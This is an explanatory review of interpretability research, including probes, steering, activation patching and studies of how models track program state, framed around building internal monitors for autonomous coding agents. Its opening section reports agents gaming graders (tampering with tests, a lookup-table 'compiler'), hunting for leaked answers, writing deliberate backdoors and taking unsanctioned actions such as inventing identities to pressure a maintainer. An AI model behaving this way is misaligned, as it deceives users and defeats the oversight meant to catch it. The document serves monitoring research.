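# What internal studies of code processing imply for monitoring autonomous coding agents

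## Risks from coding agents and ways to read a model's internal states

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human intervention. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such tools daily at work. It also cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of the company's new code. People review a shrinking share of the code that agents write.

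Most automatic checks examine a coding agent's output. Static analysis applies rules to code without running it, tests run the code, and a text monitor (usually another language model) reads the agent's visible text, code or actions. An internal monitor would instead read the numbers that a model computes while it processes the code. If a model represents the code it writes, those representations might reveal that the code is unsafe or that the agent is working against its user. Either problem can occur without the other.

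### Four kinds of failure

It helps to distinguish failures caused by the code from failures caused by the agent's purpose, meaning the outcome its steps work toward.

An accidental vulnerability is a security hole that the agent did not intend to create. Sun and colleagues gave five frontier agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. The less secure version lowered the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The models can evidently recognise many of the flaws they write, which is encouraging for internal monitoring. But the agents identified these flaws when asked afterwards, so the result doesn't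 show whether the models' internal states marked the code as unsafe while the agents were writing it.

Passing tests by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task is a form of reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on reward signals for coding agents, distinguishes test-oracle tampering, in which the agent alters the tests or their expected outputs, from visible-test overfitting, in which it writes code specialised to the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of overfitting in which both the code and its purpose were at fault: a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

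A coding agent's purpose can be wrong even when its code is correct. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model looked for it anyway, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. If a model had found that fix and pasted it in, the code would have been correct, and no inspection of it would have revealed a problem.

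Test results are a poor guide to purpose too. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as a gap:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features as a real user would. At the 90th percentile, the gap between results on the two sets of tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. But an agent that tried honestly and built a badly organised program would produce the same gap as one that gamed the tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is at least as consistent with incompetence as with cheating.

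A code backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone deliberately writes into a program. Its code can be identical to an accidental bug. A missing bounds check, for example, looks the same whether the agent omitted it on purpose or by mistake. A tool that reads only the code may find the weakness, but it cannot determine whether it was deliberate, so a reviewer would not know whether to patch one line or distrust everything else the agent wrote.

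An agent can take harmful actions during a long task without writing faulty code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports from the company's internal use of a long-running model that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads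 to an outcome the user would never approve.

AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete the task. Anthropic investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models and named one of the recurring problems "recklessness", a readiness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Sabotage is different because the agent deliberately acts against the interests of the user it works for. A monitor that has learned to recognize only the internal signs of sabotage could easily miss a reckless agent doing damage.

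### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in code, also brackets and operators. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

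h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector after that layer's attention block has made its addition. The hidden state, or activation, is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. Take the name `price` in the line `total = price * 2`. Its first vector comes from a table and has nothing to do with this particular program. By the middle layers attention may have added that an earlier line assigned `price` a number, if the model keeps track of such things.

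In the models that agents run on, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so a hidden state cannot reflect code that comes later. This matters for flaws of omission. When an agent leaves out a bounds check, no token contains the mistake, and evidence of it can appear only after the code passes the point where the check belonged. Whoever builds a monitor therefore has to choose which token to read as well as which layer.

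### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They collect examples with known labels, say functions with and without a vulnerability, run the model on each and save the hidden states. They either pick one token, often the last, or combine the states of many tokens, for instance by averaging. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe then learns a list of weights w and a constant b that give each state h a score:

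score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A function with the hidden state (0.6, 0.2, 1.0) scores 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Another with the hidden state (0.1, 0.4, 0.8) scores 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.8. If positive scores mean "vulnerable", the probe flags only the first function.

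There is a simpler recipe. Average the hidden states of the vulnerable examples, average those of the secure ones, and subtract:

v = mean(h, vulnerable) − mean(h, secure)

With averages of (0.7, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), v is (0.5, −0.4, 0). The third entry is zero because it is the same in both averages. A vector like v is a direction in the space of hidden states along which the property varies, and v·h measures how far a new state h lies along that direction.

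A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information is recoverable from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, since it may have no effect on later layers. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that a linear formula can't capture. Barez and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough probe can do well by fitting noise. They recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control. An accuracy of 85% on the real labels means little if the control reaches 80% on the random ones.

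If a probe detects information that the model itself ignores, this matters less for an alarm than for an explanation, since an alarm can still work from that information. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and triage, but not as a basis for judging whether a model is safe. The danger for a monitor is that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as the coding style of the projects that supplied the vulnerable examples. It would then pass its original test but fail out-of-distribution, on data unlike its training data.

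### Changing the states to see what happens

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states to change what the model outputs:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the states are pushed. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers subtract the average state on requests that a model answers from the average state on requests it declines. Moving the states along the resulting direction strongly changes how readily the model refuses. Researchers can also delete a direction from the states. If the model then does worse at a task that needs the information carried by that direction, it was relying on the direction. If its performance doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

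Activation patching copies hidden states, or the outputs of single components, from one run of the model into another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known version that uses the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers run the model on the intact sentence and save every hidden state. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. They then repeat the noisy run with one saved state restored, at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. Repeating this across layers and tokens maps where the fact passes through the network. For code, the two runs could use programs that differ only in the type of one variable. Each location tested needs its own run, so the amount of computation grows with the number of locations.

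If changing a hidden state in this way reliably changes the output, the state influences the output. A probe result cannot establish that influence. However, a steering vector may shift several properties at once or work through a route that the model does not normally take. A direction that works on one kind of input can also fail on another.

Probes and directions both require someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite hidden states as a few active features out of many. Single entries in a hidden state are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder expands the state into a much longer list a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and rebuilds the state from it as ĥ. Training minimises

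‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt state. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in a, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it, for example "unclosed bracket". The name is a guess until tests that steer or delete the feature support it. Zhang and colleagues also list practical drawbacks: training takes a lot of computation, many features never activate, and small errors in the rebuilt state can add up.

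### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives four bad pieces of code the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless pieces the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four bad pieces, so its recall (the share of bad cases flagged) is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless pieces, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

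AUROC (or AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the bad piece has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it leaves out the choice of threshold, which a working monitor requires. Where bad cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

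### Whose hidden states

An internal monitor can read the hidden states of the agent itself or those of a reviewer, a second model that checks the agent's code. Wiryadi (2026) points out in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* that the most widely used agents are closed-weight, so the teams that deploy them cannot see their hidden states. Those teams can instead run an open-weight reviewer on their own machines and probe it. Wiryadi's probes on five such models reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on the kinds of flaw they were trained on.

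The two set-ups suit different failures. A reviewer has only the code and any accompanying text, which may be enough to detect an accidental vulnerability or a lookup table presented as a compiler. If an accidental vulnerability and a deliberate backdoor are identical code, and the reviewer receives nothing else, its hidden states will be the same for both. Only the agent's own states could differ, and for closed-weight agents, only the developer and anyone it grants access can read them.

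## Probing studies of syntax and program structure

Before a program can run, a parser has to identify which pieces of the code belong together. Since about 2021, researchers have trained probes to test whether the hidden states of language models contain this structure. They started with small models and later studied larger ones, including models working as coding agents.

### Abstract syntax trees

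An abstract syntax tree (AST) shows how the parts of a program nest. In the expression `price * 2 + tax`, multiplication comes before addition, so the tree has a sum at the top, with one branch for the product of `price` and `2` and another for the variable `tax`. In `price * (2 + tax)`, the same names and operators form a different tree, with the product at the top.

A parser can produce the exact syntax tree for any amount of code with very little compute. Researchers therefore don't need probes to find the tree, but they can compare a probe's output with it to measure how much structure the probe recovers. If hidden states lacked even this much structure, a probe would be unlikely to detect whether a check guards an array access.

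### Rebuilding the tree from hidden states

A simple probe outputs one score, while a tree has many parts. Hernández López, Sánchez Cuadrado and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, got around this by turning each tree into lists that a simple probe can predict. They first convert it into a binary tree, in which every branching point has exactly two branches, and add unlabelled points (Ø) where the original has more. Then they write down three lists:

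- d holds one number for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the height of the lowest branching point that joins them.
- c holds the label of that branching point.
- u holds labels that belong to a single token, such as "break statement" for `break`.

For `price * 2 + tax`, d is (2, 1, 3, 1) and c is (product, Ø, sum, Ø), while u contains no labels. The largest number in d falls between `2` and `+`, so the tree splits there first. Repeating this step in each part recovers the whole tree. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

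The probe reads hidden states of 768 entries. It multiplies each by a matrix B that projects it into a space of 128 dimensions, and predicts d from the squared distance between neighbouring tokens:

d̂ᵢ = ‖Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ‖²

The probe predicts the label at the same place by comparing the difference between the two projections with one learned vector per label and picking the best match. A fixed procedure then rebuilds the tree from the predicted lists.

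The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 code samples in each of three languages. They scored the rebuilt trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted pieces that are correct with the share of true pieces found. A predicted piece counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token match those of a true piece. The table gives the F1 at each model's best layer, with the layer in brackets.

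| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| CodeT5, encoder | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| CodeBERT's initial token vectors | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

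The last two rows are baselines with random layers or no layers. The same probe recovers about half as much from them, so most of the difference must come from what the models learned in training. In the trained models, the probe recovers the most from the middle layers. The best projection size was 64 to 128 dimensions, or 8 to 17% of the hidden state.

Although RoBERTa was trained on English text, it outperformed CodeBERTa, a code model, in two of the three languages. Some of the recovered structure may therefore reflect a general ability to group nested text and have little to do with programming.

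*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) adapted the method to much smaller models built for single maintenance jobs, such as finding duplicated code. It built its lists directly from the syntax tree or from a graph of the program's control flow, because binary trees could have produced lists of more than 4,000 entries from an input of 128. The models captured the abstract patterns their jobs required, but only a limited part of the language's syntax. Adding parameters helped somewhat but also led to overfitting. A model can evidently do useful work on code without representing all of the code's structure.

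### Variables and correctness

The syntax tree for `price * 2 + tax` doesn't show whether `tax` exists at that point in the program. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested such properties with eight tasks, seven of them on Java. For one task, they inserted a line that prints a variable, sometimes inside the block that declares it and sometimes outside, and used a linear probe to predict whether the variable was available there. The probe was wrong 1.4% of the time on the hidden states of CodeT5's encoder, the part that processes the input. In another task, they replaced one variable with another from the same snippet, and the probe's error rate in detecting the swap was 4.6%.

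CodeGPT2 did worse than the other code models at spotting swapped variables. Like the models that agents run on, it sees only earlier tokens, and Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the earlier code may not be enough to detect a swap.

The hardest test concerned semantic equivalence, meaning whether two programs compute the same thing. It used 934 Python solutions to one contest problem, of which the judges had accepted 550 and rejected 384. The probe on CodeT5 distinguished accepted from rejected solutions about 77% of the time, but a classifier that used only token counts did nearly as well. Developers of detectors for faulty code should run the same comparison.

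Masking parts of the code showed what the probes depended on. Masking punctuation hurt performance most in almost every task, while masking keywords such as `for` and `if` had little effect. Renaming variables mattered mainly when the task was to guess a variable's name. Brackets and semicolons mark structure in Java, so it is reasonable for a probe to rely on them, but such a probe may transfer poorly to Python, which marks blocks by indentation.

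Troshin and Chirkova found that fine-tuning a model called PLBART to classify code, for instance as defective or not, removed more of this structural information than fine-tuning it to generate or translate code. They suspect that the classifiers came to rely on superficial cues. If larger models show the same loss, that is a reason to probe a reviewer model without first retraining it as a bug detector.

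Studies disagree on how much these results depend on training with code. Troshin and Chirkova found that BERT, a text model, did worse than the code models on 6 of 8 tasks. In *INSPECT* (2023), most code models beat BERT on only 7 of 15 tasks. Karmakar and Robbes had already noted in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) that the code models' margin over BERT was surprisingly small.

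### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A hidden state contains a lot of information about which token it belongs to. Given enough examples, a flexible probe could learn the right label for each token from that information alone, even if the model had computed no structure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this objection to probes of English grammar and proposed a test for it.

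In their version, called a control task, every word keeps its random label wherever it appears. If "dog" draws the label "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. No model could have learned these labels from its training text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech as labels. In the control task, each word was given a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have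 got most of its score by memorising.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scored higher because it made each word's identity easier to read.

Scores on control tasks don't measure the probe alone, because hidden states encode the identity of each word, which also helps with the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74% on a control task, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the hidden states. A property that is easy to extract then scores better than one that requires a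 large probe or many examples.

A probe could pass any of these checks by detecting a real cue that happens to accompany the structure. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that probes of English grammar can fail on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Those probes had presumably learned which words tend to go together.

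*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) has the most careful control of this kind for code. Its prompts used a Python keyword either in its normal role, such as `for` at the head of a loop, or inside a string, comment or variable name. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B distinguished these uses with 97.6 to 99.7% accuracy at each of the model's 28 layers, across 24 constructs. The keyword is the same in both cases, so its identity can't explain the result, but a nearby quotation mark or comment sign might. That explanation is more plausible because the earliest layers did about as well as the rest.

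### Layers and neurons in larger models

Larger models don't fit well with the pattern found in small models, where syntax seemed to be encoded in the middle layers. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) trained linear probes to predict the type of syntax-tree node that each token belongs to, such as a function definition or a loop. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, accuracy was highest in the first layers, fell to its lowest point in the middle (around layer 9 and layer 36 respectively) and then recovered.

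The middle layers, by contrast, produced similar states for a function before and after the researchers renamed its variables, and for versions of the same function in different languages. Yin and colleagues conclude that these layers represent what a program does and drop some grammatical detail. This need not contradict *AST-Probe*, which studied different models and examined how neighbouring tokens join up rather than each token's type.

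Wilam found that the signal specific to a construct, as opposed to its keyword, was clearest in different layers even in two models of similar size. These were around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The constructs with the most neurons of their own were broadly the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Someone who moves a monitor from one model to another could therefore reuse the list of constructs to look for, but would have to search for the layer again.

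Some neurons matter mainly for one programming language. A neuron here is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation is one number. Yin and colleagues scored each neuron n for each language L by

score(n, L) = average over code in L of |activation| × |gradient|

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's prediction error depends on that activation. A neuron counted as language-specific if its top score was at least 1.5 times its score in any other language and it ranked in the top 1% overall.

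In Llama-3.1-8B only 315 neurons, 0.023% of the total, were specific to Go. Setting them to zero cut the share of Go problems the model solved within three attempts from 34.8% to 4.3%. Python fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%, and zeroing 315 random neurons left Go at 32.9%. Unlike a probe result, this shows that the model needs these neurons to write Go. Other languages were harder to separate. Zeroing the Python neurons also cut JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%, although the same test on the Qwen model hardly affected JavaScript.

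Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, had less success finding neurons specific to each of 11 programming languages. They used only how often each neuron was active, and could not isolate effective sets for C# and Java. They attribute this to these languages sharing most of their representation with others. The method is probably part of the reason too, because when Yin and colleagues tried the same measure on Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the supposed Java neurons slightly improved the model's Java. A monitoring probe trained on Python may rely on units that matter little when the agent switches to Go.

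Kargaran and colleagues also read hidden states without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the state at an intermediate layer. That step normally turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. The researchers had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate code snippets among seven programming languages. In the first half of the layers, no keyword had a noticeable probability. From about layer 15, the probabilities of English words and of keywords from various programming languages rose sharply, and in later layers the correct token became more probable than these. While CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, words such as `range`, `until` and `interval` appeared in the intermediate layers. Rust writes a range as two dots, and none of those words is a keyword in either language.

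The logit lens has no trained parts, so Hewitt and Liang's objection doesn't apply to it. But it can only show what resembles a token in the model's vocabulary. For example, there is a token for "range", but probably none for an index that hasn't been checked.

### Control flow and data flow

Many security flaws depend on relations that a syntax tree does not show directly. A control-flow graph links each statement to the ones that can run next, a data-flow graph links each use of a variable to the place its value came from, and a control-dependency graph links a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs. In a control-dependency graph, a missing bounds check appears as an array access that does not depend on any test of the index.

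*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on these graphs. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a given graph links two code fragments from Java, C and C++ programs, and later extended the study to larger models. They measured accuracy with Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. The smaller models scored above 0.7 on whether two fragments belong to the same part of the syntax tree, and CodeBERT scored above 0.6 on control and data dependencies. Scores for control flow were the lowest of the three graphs.

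The larger models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, had no clear advantage, and their early layers did better than their late ones. The probe in this study was a small neural network, a type that Hewitt and Liang found unselective, so the scores may overstate what the models encode. Troshin and Chirkova's linear probes on CodeT5's encoder had an error rate of 16% on data-flow links, compared with 1.4% on whether a variable was available.

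Little work has followed, and almost none of it has probed for control-flow graphs in the models that agents currently run on. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) tests for data-flow links, but does so to compare a transformer with a different architecture of similar size. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025) asked models to write out control-flow graphs, and GPT-4 got only 9 of 125 loop links right. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a test of written answers would miss links that the hidden states contain but the model fails to write out.

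*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest to a test on working agents, though it covers properties of the whole program, such as whether it compiles, rather than the links within it. Probes on the hidden states of two agents predicted every property above chance, with the strongest signal in the middle layers. AUROC reached 0.78 on data in several languages, where a little over half of the programs compiled. A compiler can determine perfectly whether a program compiles, but the result matters because it suggests that an agent's hidden states carry information about the state of its program while it works.

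Probing studies show that nesting, variable scope and the role of a keyword can be recovered from hidden states. The evidence is weaker for data dependencies and weakest for control flow. Determining whether models use any of this information requires interventions and tests of the later layers. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that those layers may be unable to decode an answer that an outside probe recovers.

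## Experiments on how models track variables and program state

A program's syntax tree stays the same while the program runs, but the values of its variables change. The values at a given moment make up the program state. To test whether a model tracks this state, researchers need to know the true state at every step, so many experiments use tiny artificial languages and models trained only on them.

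### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid. Their version had five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It had no loops or conditionals, which other researchers have studied in pretrained code models. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each on five starting grids. They then trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on text that listed each program's five starting and final grids, followed by the program. The training text never included the intermediate grids.

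The trained model wrote a correct program for new pairs of grids 92.4% of the time. Knowing where the robot is after the operations so far would help the model choose the next one, so Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a probe with two hidden layers.

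For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, about 10% of them correct. The programs then became more varied, and the share of correct ones rose to 25%. In the last quarter of training, that share rose above 90%, and the linear probe's score rose with it. Over the second half of training, the probe's score accounted for about 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs.

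The probes could also predict the robot's state after operations that the model had not yet written. Two operations ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for guessing that nothing would change. One operation ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, below the guess's 83.9%. The guess has an advantage because it starts from the true current state, but this is still weak evidence of planning.

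### Separating the model's work from the probe's

Hewitt and Liang's objection applies here too, since the hidden states could contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe could learn to execute that list. Their random labels can't test this, because random robot positions would bear no relation to the operations. Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the operations instead:

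1. They kept the programs that the model had written and the hidden states saved along the way.
2. They redefined the operations. In the "flip" version, turn left and turn right trade places. In the "adversarial" version nothing keeps its meaning: turn right now means move, for example, and move means turn left.
3. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new definitions, which gave a new true state after each operation.
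4. They trained a new probe to predict these new states from the old hidden states.
5. They compared its score with the original probe's.

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Under the original rules, the robot ends one square to the east. Under the flip rules, it ends one square to the west. Under the adversarial rules, it moves one square north and then turns to face west.

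If the hidden states contain only a list of operations, a probe should be able to learn any of these rules about equally well. If they contain the robot's actual state, the new probe has to convert that state into a different one and should do worse.

| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

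The new probes did worse in every case, so the hidden states must contain more than a list. But the gap was smallest for the most powerful probe, at only 1.7 points under the flip rules, so it is unclear how much of the 82.3% comes from the model rather than the probe.

The baseline also showed that the original probe's scores were misleading early in training, when the model wrote nearly the same program for every input. The original probe often scored well then, but the flip probe scored about as well, which suggests that both had only learned what those few programs do.

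Jin and Rinard never altered the hidden states to test whether the model uses this information.

### Variables and addressable memory

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small 12-layer Transformer on programs of 16 assignments followed by a query, and intervened on the model. Each assignment gives a variable either a digit or the value of another variable. To answer the query, the model has to follow a chain of one to four assignments back to a digit and ignore the other chains.

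Accuracy rose in jumps. The model first learned only that the answer is a digit, which made it right 12% of the time. It then reached 56%, largely by answering with the digit on the first line, which often worked because the longer chains tended to start near the top. It learned to follow chains in general only later, and accuracy then passed 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues used activation patching between each program and a copy that started the queried chain of assignments with a different digit. In most programs, patching switched the answer to the new digit when applied to hidden states at the right-hand sides of those assignments, and the value moved from one right-hand side to the next through successive layers.

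Wu and colleagues compare this to addressable memory, in which a computer stores each value under an address and looks it up there. The hidden state at the right-hand side of an assignment works as the storage cell. One part of that hidden state contains the digit, and another contains the variable's name, which serves as the address. Swapping only the digit part between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87%.

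Consider this four-line program:

```
a = 3
b = 7
c = a
print c
```

An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in an attention block.

1. By layer 6, the hidden state at `3` contains the digit 3 and the name `a`. The state at `7` contains 7 and `b`.
2. Around layers 6 and 7, attention heads copy the 3 to the `a` on the right of `c = a`. The state there now links the value 3 with the name `c`.
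3. By layer 10, the `c` in the last line has been matched with that state and has received the 3.
4. Heads in layer 11 pass the 3 to the final token, where the model gives its answer.

The 7 stays where it is, since nothing in the chain refers to `b`.

The trained model would probably not process this program that way, because the answer is on the first line. In such cases it kept using its early shortcut, sending the first digit straight to the final token in layer 1. With this shortcut, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. When the answer was further down, the general mechanism handled chains of up to 13 assignments, far more than the four it had seen in training.

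Wu and colleagues also used linear probes to try to read the whole program state at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes recovered the full state only 8.9% of the time and the value of an individual assigned variable 30.9% of the time, yet the model answered almost every query correctly. The values were available but scattered across many tokens, so an internal monitor that reads one token at the end of a function could miss them.

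### Two ways of tracking swaps

In Wu's programs, the model mainly looks up values. Tracking is harder when the state keeps changing, as when a program repeatedly swaps different pairs of variables with `a, b = b, a`. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 successive rearrangements. Theorists can convert many other tracking problems into rearrangements of five objects, so the task is broader than it sounds.

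Li and colleagues found that the models' behaviour fitted one of two mechanisms, both faster than the obvious method of applying one rearrangement after another. They found no evidence of that slower method, which would need 100 layers for 100 rearrangements if each took one layer.

An associative scan merges neighbouring rearrangements first. With eight of them, the first layer combines 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. The second layer joins those pairs into groups of four, and the third joins the groups into one. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result. In the idealised version,

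h(t, ℓ) = h(t − 2^(ℓ−1), ℓ − 1) · h(t, ℓ − 1)

where h(t, ℓ) is what the model stores at step t after layer ℓ, and the dot means "followed by". Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so 100 steps need only seven layers. Until the last merge, the hidden state contains a combined rearrangement of recent steps and not the current order of the objects. A probe looking for the current order would find it only in the later layers.

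The other mechanism first computes the parity of the rearrangement, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps to produce. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of the 120 for five objects. A scan then identifies the correct order among those that remain.

Probes and patching distinguished the two mechanisms. In both kinds of model, the accuracy of a probe for the final order rose roughly exponentially with depth. A linear probe could also read the parity from fairly early layers in the parity models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the others. Li and colleagues caution that such patterns are necessary for each mechanism but don't prove that a model uses it.

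A model's architecture and starting weights mostly determined which mechanism it learned, but sometimes the order of the training data alone made the difference. The parity models generally did worse on longer sequences, where they began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. This complicates monitoring because a probe for parity could work on one model and fail on another with the same design and the same accuracy on ordinary inputs.

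Training also gave Li's models the correct order after every step, which ordinary code rarely does. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into Python sessions in which `print` commands revealed part of the state. A pretrained Transformer with 0.6 billion parameters quickly lost track as the prints got further apart. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), a model trained on execution traces tracked long sequences when the trace contained the full state after every step, and most of its failures began with a wrongly generated command.

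### Do pretrained models update a state at all?

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the earlier account more than it supports it. The study used pretrained models, including CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and short English texts. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

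If a model updated the state of all the boxes as it read, a probe at the last token should be able to recover which box each object is in. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes stayed below 30% accuracy for the objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object is in the box named in the question reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. The model seems to collect the relevant facts only once the question names a box.

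The model also didn't work through the changes layer by layer. If it had, probes for the box's earlier contents should have peaked in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, and they didn't. Tang and colleagues contrast this with Li's models and suspect the models differ because their own texts name every object, so the model can simply retrieve the names.

Training probably matters too. Li's models had to give the state after every step, and Jin and Rinard's model needed the robot's state to choose its next operation. Ordinary text and code seldom require a full account of the state. The new study does support one of Wu's findings, that a model can answer a question about one value without keeping the whole state in any single vector.

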